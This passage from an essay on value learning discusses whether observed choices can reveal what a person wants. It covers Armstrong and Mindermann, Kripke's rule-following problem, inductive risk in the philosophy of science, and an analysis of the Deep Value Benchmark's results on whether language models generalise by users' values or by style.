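Here *R* is the reward function, which describes what the person wants. The planner *p* is whatever turns those wants into actions, including every bias and slip. Any policy π is compatible with any reward function, because we can always choose a planner that produces π whatever the person wants. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any account of what a person wants.

For example, suppose a user takes the formal assistant from every pair, including swapped ones. At least four accounts fit.

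| What the user wants | How the user turns wants into choices |
|---|---|
| Formal prose | Picks what they want |
| To avoid harm | Mistakes polished prose for careful advice |
| Nothing in particular | Picks the formal assistant whatever they want |
| Informal prose | Always picks the opposite of what they want |

The last two are absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity, measured by program length, doesn't exclude them. Any planner and reward function that together produce π contain enough information to compute π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. But given π, a few extra instructions are enough to build a degenerate pair. One has a reward function that is zero everywhere and a planner that outputs π. Another has a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does and a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, so everything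 the person does is perfectly rational. Both pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible.

Any sensible account of a person can be reversed by putting a minus sign in front of the reward function and using a planner that reverses the sign again before acting. The behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

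Both results depend on the programming language, since these operations have to be short in it. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to contain a great deal of detail about human error. In one experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what these people wanted has to specify how much the digits biased them in each case. The point about reversal doesn't depend on the conjecture.

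More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows the whole policy. This makes their problem worse than ordinary confounding, which a swapped pair can resolve. It is milder in that all four accounts in the table predict the same choices, so a learner that only has to predict the user can ignore the differences between them. The differences matter to an assistant that is supposed to act for the user, because it should give the first user formal prose and warn the second that formal prose doesn't show that advice is careful.

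People nevertheless judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation, for example that someone who keeps picking a thing usually wants it. In the terms used here, each is a normative prior, an assumption, made before seeing the evidence, about what a learner ought to infer or what ought to matter.

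Studying what happens in the user's head would not remove the need for such assumptions. A planner is supposed to describe a real process, so evidence about that process could make some accounts much less plausible. For example, a study of the user's eye movements might show that the user reads the advice closely and hardly notices the prose. But someone would still have to decide which processes in the user's brain count as wanting and which count as mistakes, because the eye movements don't settle that.

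### Plus and quus

All of this assumes that there is a fact about which rule the person has in mind, even if it is hard to discover. In a 1982 book about Ludwig Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke presented a sceptic who doubts that there is such a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the argument and the main replies.

Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. The sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant another function, quus:

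*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise

If so, the answer that agrees with your past meaning is 5. Every sum you have done fits both functions. If you reply that you were following a general rule, such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together, the sceptic can also reinterpret "count" to mean something else for large heaps.

Kripke's sceptical problem resembles Goodman's riddle but goes further. Goodman asked which rule the evidence supports. Kripke's sceptic grants that you know all your past behaviour and everything that has passed through your mind, and asks which of these facts makes it true that you meant addition by "plus". If none does, there is nothing for a learner to get right. A teacher who says "I meant harm avoidance" could not then refute the suggestion that "harm avoidance" had always meant avoiding harm until the end of next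 year and being fair from then on.

Some philosophers reply that you meant plus because you were disposed to say 125 if anyone asked you for 68 + 57. One objection is that some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them. You have no disposition to add those, so your dispositions also fit a version of quus that differs from plus only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn answered that a glass can be fragile even in places it will never reach, such as Alpha Centauri. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could be there and still be the same glass, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers.

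This reply also has difficulty with mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. We want to call this answer wrong, but if dispositions fix the meaning, the person has correctly computed some other function. Jared Warren proposed in 2020 to count only what people stably do in normal conditions, when they are clear-headed and nothing interferes with their thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who meant quus could also answer 125 in those conditions, by mistake. To exclude this, we would have to say that conditions are normal only when people answer according to what they mean, which assumes what we wanted to explain. Kripke stressed that dispositions concern what you will say, while meaning concerns what you ought to say.

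These objections are weaker in the user's case than in arithmetic. The value rule and the style rule give different answers for a pair that anyone could offer tomorrow, so the user's dispositions can distinguish the two rules, even if they can't exclude every quus-like variant. But the problem about mistakes remains. If the user chooses the formal assistant from a swapped pair late at night, the dispositions alone don't determine whether this is a lapse from the value rule or part of a more complicated rule that the user was following.

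Kripke's own response, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, appeals to the community. He accepted that no fact about you alone makes it true that you meant plus. But we may still say that you mean it if your answers agree with other people's often enough, and saying so is useful because it tells us whom to trust to count out five apples. Critics point out that a community's past answers are also finite, and fit quus-like functions as well as yours do. Boghossian and others add that this response relies on a rule for when we may say that someone means plus, and if there are no facts about which rule anyone follows, there is no fact about whether we follow that one either. The response is also harder to apply in practice to values, because people agree far less about what counts as harm than about sums.

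A third group holds that meaning plus is a basic fact about a person, which nothing simpler explains. Kripke called this desperate, since it leaves the state mysterious and doesn't explain how something in a finite mind could settle infinitely many answers. Boghossian replied that Kripke had not shown that there is anything wrong with such facts. John McDowell thought that the puzzle arises only if we suppose that whatever is in someone's mind needs interpreting before it can apply to anything. (David Lewis gave a different answer, that adding is a more natural thing to mean than quadding.)

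The primitivist reply may be right, and it fits how people usually know what they mean without working it out from their past behaviour. But it gives a learner very little help. If it is a basic fact that the developer intended the value rule, the developer can tell the learner so, but forty formal, harm-avoiding examples would also fit a developer who intended something else.

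## The view that values and the cost of error must decide

According to a fifth view, when the evidence doesn't settle which generalization is correct, an assistant should choose by comparing how bad the possible mistakes would be. An assistant that has to serve the user today can't wait for the developer to explain what the examples meant, and whatever it does may be a mistake. How bad a mistake is depends on what matters to people, so ethical and practical values have a legitimate part in the decision.

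Philosophers of science call accuracy an epistemic value, because it is an aim of inquiry itself. Protecting patients and saving money are non-epistemic values. Many philosophers have held that only epistemic values should influence which hypotheses scientists accept, a position known as the value-free ideal.

### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave a famous argument against this ideal. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. This argument is about scientific reasoning itself. Rudner did not rely on the familiar points that scientists are human and study what they care about, since a defender of the ideal can reply that these matters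 lie outside that reasoning.

Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with one that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Most people would want to be much surer about the drug. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

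We can put a number on "strong enough". Suppose that wrongly accepting a hypothesis costs *a*, wrongly rejecting it costs *b*, and a correct decision costs nothing. If the hypothesis has probability *p*, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a* and rejecting it an expected cost of *pb*. Accepting is therefore better when

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If passing a poisonous drug is 99 times as bad as throwing away a safe one, the inspector should pass the drug only if the probability that it is safe exceeds 0.99. If the two mistakes about the buckles are equally bad, a probability above 0.5 is enough to accept them. An inspector who is 90 per cent sure in both cases should accept the buckles and reject the drug.

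In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas develops the argument using the philosopher Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk", the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Hempel thought that a value judgement can never be evidence for or against a factual claim, but that nobody can say what a good rule for accepting claims would be without saying how good or bad each possible outcome is. Douglas therefore distinguishes two roles for values. Values play a direct role when scientists rule out an experiment on people who have not consented, because the experiment itself would wrong them. Values play an indirect role when scientists consider what would happen if a result were mistaken.

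Hempel applied this only to the final acceptance of a hypothesis. Douglas argues that scientists also take inductive risks when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. Her examples come from studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some animals get cancer without any dioxin, so researchers must decide how much higher the cancer rate in dosed animals has to be before they attribute the difference to dioxin. With a stricter standard of statistical significance, they get fewer false alarms but miss more real effects. Missing a real effect may leave people exposed to a carcinogen, while a false alarm may lead to costly, unnecessary regulation.

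Researchers can reduce both kinds of error by running a better experiment, for example one with more animals, but a learner with confounded evidence can't reduce both by collecting more of the same kind of evidence.

### Reporting probabilities instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A physician is deciding whether to give it to a child, and a vet whether to give it to a pet monkey. The probability may be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child. A scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis will serve one of them badly, and always applying the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone who has less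 at stake. If the scientist reports the probability instead, the physician and the vet can each decide by also considering how bad each possible error would be in their own case.

An analyst who has seen the user's forty choices could likewise report a probability for each rule and leave one developer to decide how to build a letter-writing tool and another how to build a medical adviser.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that announcing a probability of 0.6 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.6, which again raises the question of how sure one needs to be. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. Some defenders of the value-free ideal add that having a degree of confidence is not an act, so there is no act whose risks need weighing. This seems right for an ideal reasoner, whose confidence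 follows from a prior and the evidence. But Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, a preprint of December 2025, points out that providing a probability is different from having one, because people who build a model to produce a figure have to make practical choices.

Jeffrey saw great difficulties in his own position. It needs a satisfactory theory of how probable a given body of evidence makes a hypothesis. It also bears little resemblance to science as people know it, since textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them. He thought these difficulties might be fatal, but that even then the view that scientists should accept hypotheses would still fail.

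Other objections concern what happens to a probability after someone reports it. Douglas argues that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative, and that officials who read a final result never learn of the risks the scientists took while classifying the data. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, likewise holds that scientists who advise governments must make value judgements for practical reasons. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, discusses COMPAS, a program that gives American judges a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The program leaves the decision to the judges, much as Jeffrey recommended, but Johnson cites evidence that scores from such programs sway judges' rulings. She adds that most learning programs go beyond reporting a probability and sort, filter or label cases, so their designers have already set a threshold.

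A probability reported alone is especially easy to misread when the evidence is confounded. Suppose the analyst reports "style, 60 per cent" after forty choices. The figure comes from the analyst's prior, which the choices did not shift towards style or value, but the developer will naturally read it as a discovery about the user. The analyst should therefore also report that the choices fit both rules equally well and that a different prior would have given a different figure.

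### A decision with three options

Suppose a learner gives the value rule a probability of 0.4 and the style rule a probability of 0.6, and has to pick an assistant for the user from a swapped pair. If it follows the style rule but the user goes by value, the user gets an assistant that takes less care to avoid harm, which is a loss of 10. If it follows the value rule but the user goes by style, the user gets informal prose, which is a loss of 2. The learner can also ask the user, which is a loss of 1 in time and annoyance. Assume for now that asking always leads to the right choice.

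| What the learner does | Cost if the user goes by value (0.4) | Cost if the user goes by style (0.6) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the style rule | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Follows the value rule | 0 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Asks the user | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The learner should ask. If it can't, it should follow the value rule, even though it thinks the style rule is more likely to be true.

This is consistent. If offered an even bet on which assistant the user would choose, the learner should bet on the formal one. Its belief is the same in both situations, and only the costs differ. Actions, unlike beliefs, often don't come in degrees. In Jeffrey's example, a person deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake may be fairly confident that the ice will hold, but can't arrange to fall only partway in. The learner likewise must choose one assistant, unless it asks. Someone who sees it pick the harm-avoiding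 assistant can't tell from this whether it thinks the value rule is more probable.

With the same costs, the best choice depends on *p*, the probability of the value rule. Following the style rule has an expected cost of 10*p*, following the value rule 2(1 − *p*), and asking 1. Asking is best when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.5. Below that range the learner should follow the style rule, and above it the value rule. So two learners with priors of 0.2 and 0.45 for the value rule would both ask, and would have no practical reason to settle their disagreement first. If asking were impossible, both would follow the value rule, which is the better choice whenever *p* is greater than 1/6.

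The seriousness of a mistake should not be built into the probability, because the costs already reflect it and the learner would be counting it twice. A cautious developer might set the probability of the value rule at 0.9 because ignoring someone's concern about harm would be so bad, even if the evidence warrants only 0.4. Following the value rule would then appear to have an expected cost of only 0.2, and the learner would stop asking. The true expected cost would be 1.2, which is worse than asking. The inflated probability would also mislead anyone else who used it, such as a developer of a different tool with different costs.

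Some epistemologists accept pragmatic encroachment, the thesis that evidence strong enough to justify a belief when little is at stake may not justify it when a mistake would be serious. If they are right, the learner may not be justified in concluding that the user goes by style, even if the same evidence would be enough in a guessing game. But this only raises the standard for belief. It doesn't justify concluding that the user goes by value, which is still less probable than style.

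The recommendation to follow the value rule depends heavily on the figures of 10 and 2, which might be reversed for the solicitor. An informal letter could lose a client, while an assistant that takes less care to avoid harm may still cause none in routine correspondence. If the costs are swapped, following the style rule costs 0.8, following the value rule costs 6 and asking costs 1, so the learner should follow the style rule without asking. This view therefore does not favour moral values over tastes in general. What the learner should do may also depend on whose costs it counts, because a developer may worry about lawsuits that the solicitor cares nothing about. Anyone who enters figures into the table is making an ethical judgement, often on another person's behalf, and the forty choices can't show whether that judgement is right.

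### Asking and keeping several rules open

Asking was the best option in the table partly because we assumed the answer would always be right. Suppose instead that it is right nine times in ten, whichever rule the user follows. Mistakes from acting on it then have an expected cost of 0.52, and asking adds 1. The total of 1.52 is more than the 1.2 cost of following the value rule without asking. With these figures, asking is worthwhile only if the answer is right more than about 96 per cent of the time. However, a single answer may guide many later choices. If it guided fifty, asking would add only 0.02 to the cost of each.

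The learner also needs to ask the right questions. Arbital uses the photographs of tanks to distinguish two kinds of question. Suppose the network has learned to detect brightness and queries the user to locate the exact boundary. It shows meaningless images of medium brightness, and the user, who doesn't know what they are for, says that none of them are tanks. The network then classifies only very bright pictures as tanks. The user's answers were true, but they made the wrong rule more precise. A person looking at the same photographs might notice that the labels could refer to tanks or to the weather, and ask which was meant, or draw a tank on a cloudy day to find out.

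A learner that has already settled on a style rule could make the same mistake with our user. It might offer a series of harm-avoiding assistants, each slightly less formal than the last, to find out how much formality the user insists on. That is a sensible way to refine the style rule, but unless the learner also varies how carefully the assistants avoid harm, it won't discover that it may have the wrong kind of rule.

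Arbital lists several ways in which a program might detect the ambiguity. It could generate new examples of the concept it has learned and check whether they differ from the real ones. A network that has learned brightness would produce bright, empty fields, which look unlike photographs of tanks. It could also block that concept, retrain and check whether a different one fits the labels just as well. Or it could draw a narrower boundary and, for now, count only sunny pictures that contain a tank.

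Later work has turned some of these ideas into training methods. DivDis, which Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn introduced in 2022, trains several classifiers together to fit the same labelled examples but disagree about new, unlabelled ones. A person can then label a few of the cases on which they disagree, and the program keeps the classifier that does best. The method needs separating cases, although nobody has to label them in advance. It also doesn't guarantee that any of the classifiers has learned the rule people want. One might use brightness and another the length of the shadows, in which case correct labels would only select the better of two wrong rules.

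Choosing between rules that are already listed is much easier. Suppose eight features always go together in the user's record, and the user goes by exactly one of them. A learner can offer a choice between two assistants, one with four of the features and the other with the remaining four. Either choice eliminates half of the rules, so three such pairs are enough to find the right rule if the user makes no mistakes. But the user may go by a combination of features, or by a feature the learner has never thought of.

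People are also an imperfect source of answers. A user who faces too many questions may start clicking at random, and someone dealing with an emergency may have no time to answer even one. A user may sincerely say "I care about avoiding harm" and still choose the formal assistant every time. A question can also prompt the user to form a preference on the spot. The answer is then a poor guide to the user's earlier choices, though it can perhaps still show what the assistant should do next.

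A commenter on Arbital's page doubts that finding the right question is the hard part. The commenter argues that a moderately sophisticated program could predict what people would say about an ambiguous picture, so the difficulty may lie in getting it to care about the answer. Another replies that a program can't rely on such predictions if it is still learning, by the same kind of induction, what a user is and what a user wants. The reply seems right about a system that starts from nothing, but the first comment fits a learner that already knows a lot about people. Whether that learner asks at the right moment depends more on how it weighs the consequences than on what it can infer.

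If the learner doesn't have to choose from the swapped pair, it can avoid the question by looking for another assistant that both avoids harm and writes formally, which will satisfy the user under either rule. This is a good policy for a single task. But if the learner always follows it, it will never find out which feature matters, and will have to guess when no such assistant is available.

Withholding judgement also has drawbacks. The report "the record fits both rules" is accurate, but on its own it doesn't help someone who must choose an assistant in the next minute. In that situation refusing to choose is itself an action, and the learner should compare its consequences with those of the other options.

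### Whether learning algorithms need values

Some philosophers argue that values must affect how a learning algorithm generalizes from its data, not only what it does with the resulting probabilities. Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, bases such an argument on the no-free-lunch theorem. According to this theorem, all learning procedures do equally well on unseen cases if every way of labelling those cases is equally probable.

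Dotan argues that if we assume nothing about the problem, predictive accuracy gives us no reason to prefer one hypothesis to another. We might then appeal to another epistemic virtue, such as simplicity, but we would have to justify it without appealing to accuracy, which is hard. She concludes that non-epistemic values are the natural basis for choosing. She says an advantage of arguing from a theorem is that the conclusion doesn't depend on human weakness or on the subject matter. In *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values* (2018), she had noted that writers on this question often take their examples from politically loaded or practical sciences, which invites the reply that other sciences are different.

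The philosopher Bruce Rushing objected in 2022 that equal probabilities are themselves an assumption, and that assigning them without any assumption leads to contradictions. He adapted an example from Bas van Fraassen, in which a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm and we know nothing else about them. If we divide the possible lengths into two equal ranges and treat them as equally likely, the probability that a cube's side is no longer than 1 cm is 1/2. If we instead divide the possible face areas, which go up to 4 cm², into four equal ranges, the probability that the area is no more than 1 cm² is 1/4. If we divide the possible volumes, which go up to 8 cm³, into eight equal ranges, the probability that the volume is no more than 1 cm³ is 1/8. These conditions all describe the same cubes, so the three probabilities cannot all be right.

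Dotan could avoid the contradiction by saying that the right way to describe the cubes is, for example, by length. But that is a substantive assumption about the problem, and the argument was supposed to start without any. She could also say that we choose the description for ethical or practical reasons. Rushing thinks this would assume what she set out to prove, since we might just as well choose a description because we think it is accurate.

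The objection is convincing against the claim that all hypotheses are equally likely to be accurate. Sterkenburg agrees that this claim depends on an unwarranted assumption, but he thinks Dotan doesn't need the claim. She needs only the weaker point that no one can select a hypothesis from data without further assumptions, which is true whether or not the labellings are equally probable. The remaining question is why those assumptions would have to come from non-epistemic values.

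Johnson answers that nobody can cleanly separate epistemic values from non-epistemic ones. She develops two arguments from the philosopher Helen Longino's work. One concerns how people justify their choice of standards. Scientists often prefer theories that agree with what others already accept, while some feminist philosophers prefer theories that depart from it, because accepted theories have helped to hide women's circumstances. We can't choose between these preferences on evidence alone, and Johnson argues that our reasons will include social and political ones. A programmer who prefers a simple model to a flexible one must likewise justify that choice partly by what the program is for.

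The other argument is that even an apparently neutral standard can take on the values of the society that applies it. Johnson's example is the sleeping drug Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992. The trials did not account for average differences in metabolism between men and women, and the recommended dose was the same for both. Twenty years later, researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice as much as they should, so many were still unfit to drive the next morning. Johnson thinks the researchers who ran the trials treated the male body as standard because it made for a simpler theory, and that simplicity was not a neutral aim in a society that already favoured men.

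Even if the researchers' mistake was about the facts, more concern for accuracy might not have prevented it, because a dose can be accurate on average and wrong for most women. Somebody has to decide for whom it should be accurate, and how much a mistake about each group matters. Johnson makes a similar point about loss functions, the formulas that set the penalty for each kind of error a learning program makes. If a formula is supposed to reflect real losses, its designers need a view about which losses count.

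Sterkenburg's paper is mainly an answer to Johnson, though he shares part of her conclusion. He treats a learning algorithm as a general rule combined with specific assumptions, as he and Peter Grünwald had done in 2021. The rule might be Bayesian updating, which replaces the prior probability of each hypothesis with its probability given the evidence. The assumptions might be a prior based on Haüy's principle that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form. A chemist who adopts that prior because it seems true of crystals has an epistemic reason for it. There are epistemic arguments for the general rule too. One is that a bookmaker could offer people who plan to revise their beliefs in any other way a set of bets that is certain to lose them money. A programmer can rely on those arguments without considering the politics of a particular application.

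If Hume was right, the chemist may have no ultimate justification for trusting Haüy's principle. Sterkenburg responds that social values don't supply one either, or they would have solved the problem of induction. Underdetermination by data shows that a learner needs assumptions, but not that those assumptions must be ethical or political.

In practice, though, Sterkenburg finds that non-epistemic considerations always come in. His example is a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. Their design had an epistemic basis, since it used what they knew about shapes, for instance that a detector for a local feature is likely to be useful in more than one part of an image. But they could not train the network directly to make as few mistakes as possible, because the training method needs a measure of error that changes smoothly. They used the average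 squared error instead, and also had to choose starting values and other details. These choices were partly a matter of convenience, and the evidence did not force any of them.

Johnson has a different kind of value in mind than convenience, and Sterkenburg leaves open whether the two belong together. He also concedes that designers can't always separate the choice of an algorithm from decisions about what the program is for, so social and ethical considerations plausibly influence the design too. He doesn't examine the argument from inductive risk, which he says philosophers generally consider the strongest argument for the role of values.

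Sikorski and Liu (2025), in *Non-epistemic Values and the Automation of Science*, are more optimistic about keeping non-epistemic values out of science. They also reject Dotan's use of the theorem. They point to Robot Scientist, a 2004 system that forms hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, and interprets the results, and argue that only epistemic values are involved when such a system constructs and tests hypotheses. Rudner would presumably ask who decided how much evidence the machine needs before it accepts a result. If its designers chose that threshold partly by considering how bad a mistake would be, the machine is still applying their value judgement.

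Sterkenburg's distinction is useful for the value rule and the style rule, because two developers could give the value rule the same prior of 0.7 for different reasons. One thinks people choosing between assistants usually care more about harm than about prose. The other has no opinion about people but wants the assistant to take harm seriously. If a survey found that most users choose by style, the first developer would have to lower the prior. The second could keep it, but would then be using a normative prior and should stop describing the 0.7 as an estimate of what the user is like.

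## Does following the style show that a model has erred?

None of the five views makes the value rule automatically correct when a user's choices fit both rules. The Deep Value Benchmark still counts a prediction by value as a success, and the nine language models tested on it mostly predicted by style. Their predictions may be mistakes, but they may also be defensible guesses from evidence that favours neither rule.

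### How the benchmark works

Ashkinaze and colleagues built each test from a pair of values, a pair of tastes and a setting. In one example from their appendix, the user is choosing AI assistants for legal work, the values are not harming others and correcting past errors, and the tastes are for frequent or infrequent updates. The full set has twenty pairs of tastes, eight settings, such as health care, finance and education, and eleven values drawn from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. The tastes concern behaviour as well as prose, so "style" here includes how often an assistant reports back.

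For each of 400 combinations, a language model wrote 40 confounded pairs of assistants and 40 swapped pairs. Each test prompt began with 5, 20 or 40 confounded pairs and the user's choice from each. The user always favored the same value and the same taste. The legal user, for instance, always chose the assistant that avoided harm and sent frequent updates. The prompt then described one swapped pair, such as an assistant that avoids harm and rarely interrupts and another that corrects errors and reports often, and asked which one the user would "more likely choose".

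The model could answer only "Option A" or "Option B", so it could not say that the record fitted both rules, or give a probability. It learned about the user only from the examples in the prompt, without any further training. Each swapped pair appeared in its own prompt, and the order of the options was random.

The Deep Value Generalization Rate (DVGR) is the share of swapped pairs in which the model picks the assistant with the user's value. A model that always chooses by value scores 1, one that always chooses by style scores 0, and one that picks at random scores about 0.5. Each of the nine models received 12,000 prompts, and the researchers could extract an answer from 97 per cent of the responses, for a total of 104,725 answers.

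### What the models did

The overall DVGR was 0.30, and every model scored significantly below 0.5. Ashkinaze and colleagues also tried two other versions of the question on a sample of 1,302 trials. In one, they asked the model to think step by step and write a 50-word rationale before answering. In the other, they told it to go by the user's underlying values rather than shallow preferences.

| Model, from highest to lowest original score | Original question | Told to go by values | Reasoning first |
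|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| All nine | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Ashkinaze and colleagues last revised their paper in January 2026, and nobody seems to have published results for newer models. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what current models would do, although the questions about how to interpret newer scores would be the same.

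Larger models did not do better. In five comparisons between a larger and a smaller model of the same family, the smaller one scored higher three times, and the average gap was 0.07. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for accidental patterns in training data, such as short replies in Malay and Indonesian. Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all learned such patterns, the smallest most consistently.

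The user's value made more difference than the model's size. When the user favoured tradition, which the benchmark defines as respect for traditional culture and religion, the models predicted by value 51 per cent of the time. For universalism, or concern for everyone's welfare, the figure was 42 per cent. The rates were lowest for self-improvement and fidelity, which means honesty. The setting mattered less, though rates were somewhat higher in commerce, health care and finance than in communication, education and customer service.

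A score of 0.30 could come from a moderate lean towards style on every question or from a strong lean on most of them. The models' agreement suggests that the lean varied from question to question. If every model had picked the value option with a probability of 0.3 on each question, independently of the others, two models would have given the same answer about 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). They agreed 74 per cent of the time, which a uniform preference for style would not explain, so something about particular questions led several models to the same answer.

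### A weight on value and a weight on style

The user need not follow a single rule. Let *a* be how much more the user likes harm avoidance than fairness, and *b* how much more the user likes formal prose than informal. The harm-avoiding assistant's total advantage over the fair one is then

*a* + *b* in a confounded pair, and *a* − *b* in a swapped pair.

The user's past choices depend on the sum of the two weights, but the next choice depends on their difference. To see how little the sum reveals about the difference, suppose the probability that the user picks an assistant with an advantage of *x* is 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), a common assumption in models of choice. The probability is 50 per cent for an advantage of 0 and about 95 per cent for an advantage of 3.

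| *a* (value) | *b* (style) | Chance of forty choices without an exception | Chance of taking the harm-avoider from a swapped pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| 6 | −1 | 0.76 | over 0.99 |

The last user prefers informal prose but accepted formality to get the value. All four users would probably produce the same record. The record is evidence against a user whose weights add up to only 1, since that user would make forty such choices in a row only about four times in a million.

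Since the record leaves the difference open, a learner has to rely on what it believes about people. Suppose it thinks that *a* and *b* vary independently from user to user, each in a bell curve centred on zero, with variances A and B. Once it knows that a particular user's weights add up to *S*, its best estimate of the difference is

*S* × (A − B) / (A + B)

The learner should therefore rely on whichever feature people differ about more, because a strong overall preference is more likely to come from the feature on which strong preferences are common. If the variance is 1 for value and 4 for style, a user with a sum of 5 has an expected difference of −3, so the learner should predict the formal assistant.

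This could make style a sensible prediction in many of the benchmark's tests. Almost every lawyer wants an assistant that avoids harm and corrects its errors, and few would strongly prefer one over the other. But one lawyer may hate interruptions and another may want a report every hour. A learner who believes this should expect the legal user to choose by how often the assistant sends updates, without thinking that updates matter more than harm. People openly disagree about tradition, however, and in tests of that value the models went by value about half the time. Nobody has measured how much people vary in the benchmark's values and tastes, so this is only a possible justification for the models' predictions.

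The number of examples barely affected the DVGR, which was 0.31 with the fewest examples (five according to the paper's design, four according to its results) and 0.30 with both 20 and 40. The prior-odds identity predicts this for two rules that fit every example. With two weights, more examples can strengthen a learner's lean by raising its estimate of the sum, but they cannot reverse it.

Models do learn from additional examples when the examples separate the rival rules. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared ambiguous examples with identifying ones on two tasks, using the same test questions and equal numbers of examples (two, four or eight). Two Qwen models were more accurate with the identifying examples, and the gap generally widened as the number of examples increased. This makes it less likely that the benchmark's flat scores come from a general failure to use examples.

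A flat score would also result if the models ignored the record and chose by their own preferences. The design guards against this for values, because each value appears both as the one the user prefers and as the one the user passes over. A model that favors honesty would therefore gain on some questions and lose on others. But the published procedure, as written, lists each pair of tastes in only one order. If the taste listed first was always the user's, and the models also preferred those tastes, they would have scored below 0.5 without reading the examples. A run with no examples would show how much of the result comes from this, but Ashkinaze and colleagues do not report one.

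### When one feature is easier to see

A learner may also predict by style because it can tell more easily which assistant has the style. As an illustration, take a learner that gives the value rule and the style rule a probability of 0.5 each. In a swapped pair, it is 99 per cent sure which assistant has the user's preferred style, but only 80 per cent sure which has the user's preferred value. If the user goes by value, the learner thinks there is a 0.80 chance that they will take the assistant that really has the value. If the user goes by style, it thinks there is a 0.01 chance of this. Its overall probability for the value option is

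0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.405

The other assistant is more probable, so a learner that starts with no preference between the rules and always gives its best guess will choose by style every time and score 0. To pick the value option, it would need a prior of at least 0.62 for the value rule. At the default settings the researchers used, a language model instead samples its answer according to the probabilities it has computed. A model that answered exactly in proportion to these probabilities would score about 0.41.

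The benchmark's values may have been harder to see than its tastes. The instructions for writing the options twice prohibited naming the values, but they did not prohibit naming the tastes. In the legal example, the options make it plain whether updates are regular or given only when necessary. Avoiding harm appears in one option as cross-checking information and in another as "proactively avoiding mistakes", while the rival assistant finds and corrects mistakes. A careful reader could easily miss that the user was choosing between two moral duties.

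However, the models could recognise the values when they were named. In one check, Ashkinaze and colleagues told models which of two values a user preferred, with definitions, and asked which assistant from a confounded pair the user would choose. The models picked the assistant with that value 95.3 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for human participants. If they had been as sure of the value in the main test, the learner in the illustration would give the value option a probability of about 0.48. That is still below one half, but drawing answers in proportion to their probabilities would then produce a score of about 0.48, much higher than 0.30.

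In a second check, the models learned both each assistant's value and its taste, and matched them correctly 98.7 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence that they can recognise values, because a model could get every answer right using only the tastes.

Neither check required a model to work out from a series of choices which value the user cared about, which Ashkinaze and colleagues think is the difficult part. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), which studied a different task, gives their explanation some support. It compared how people and language models recognise moralizing language, and concluded that models rely strongly on surface cues while people catch more of the subtle or implicit cases. However, people and models disagreed fundamentally in only twelve cases, so the contrast should not be exaggerated.

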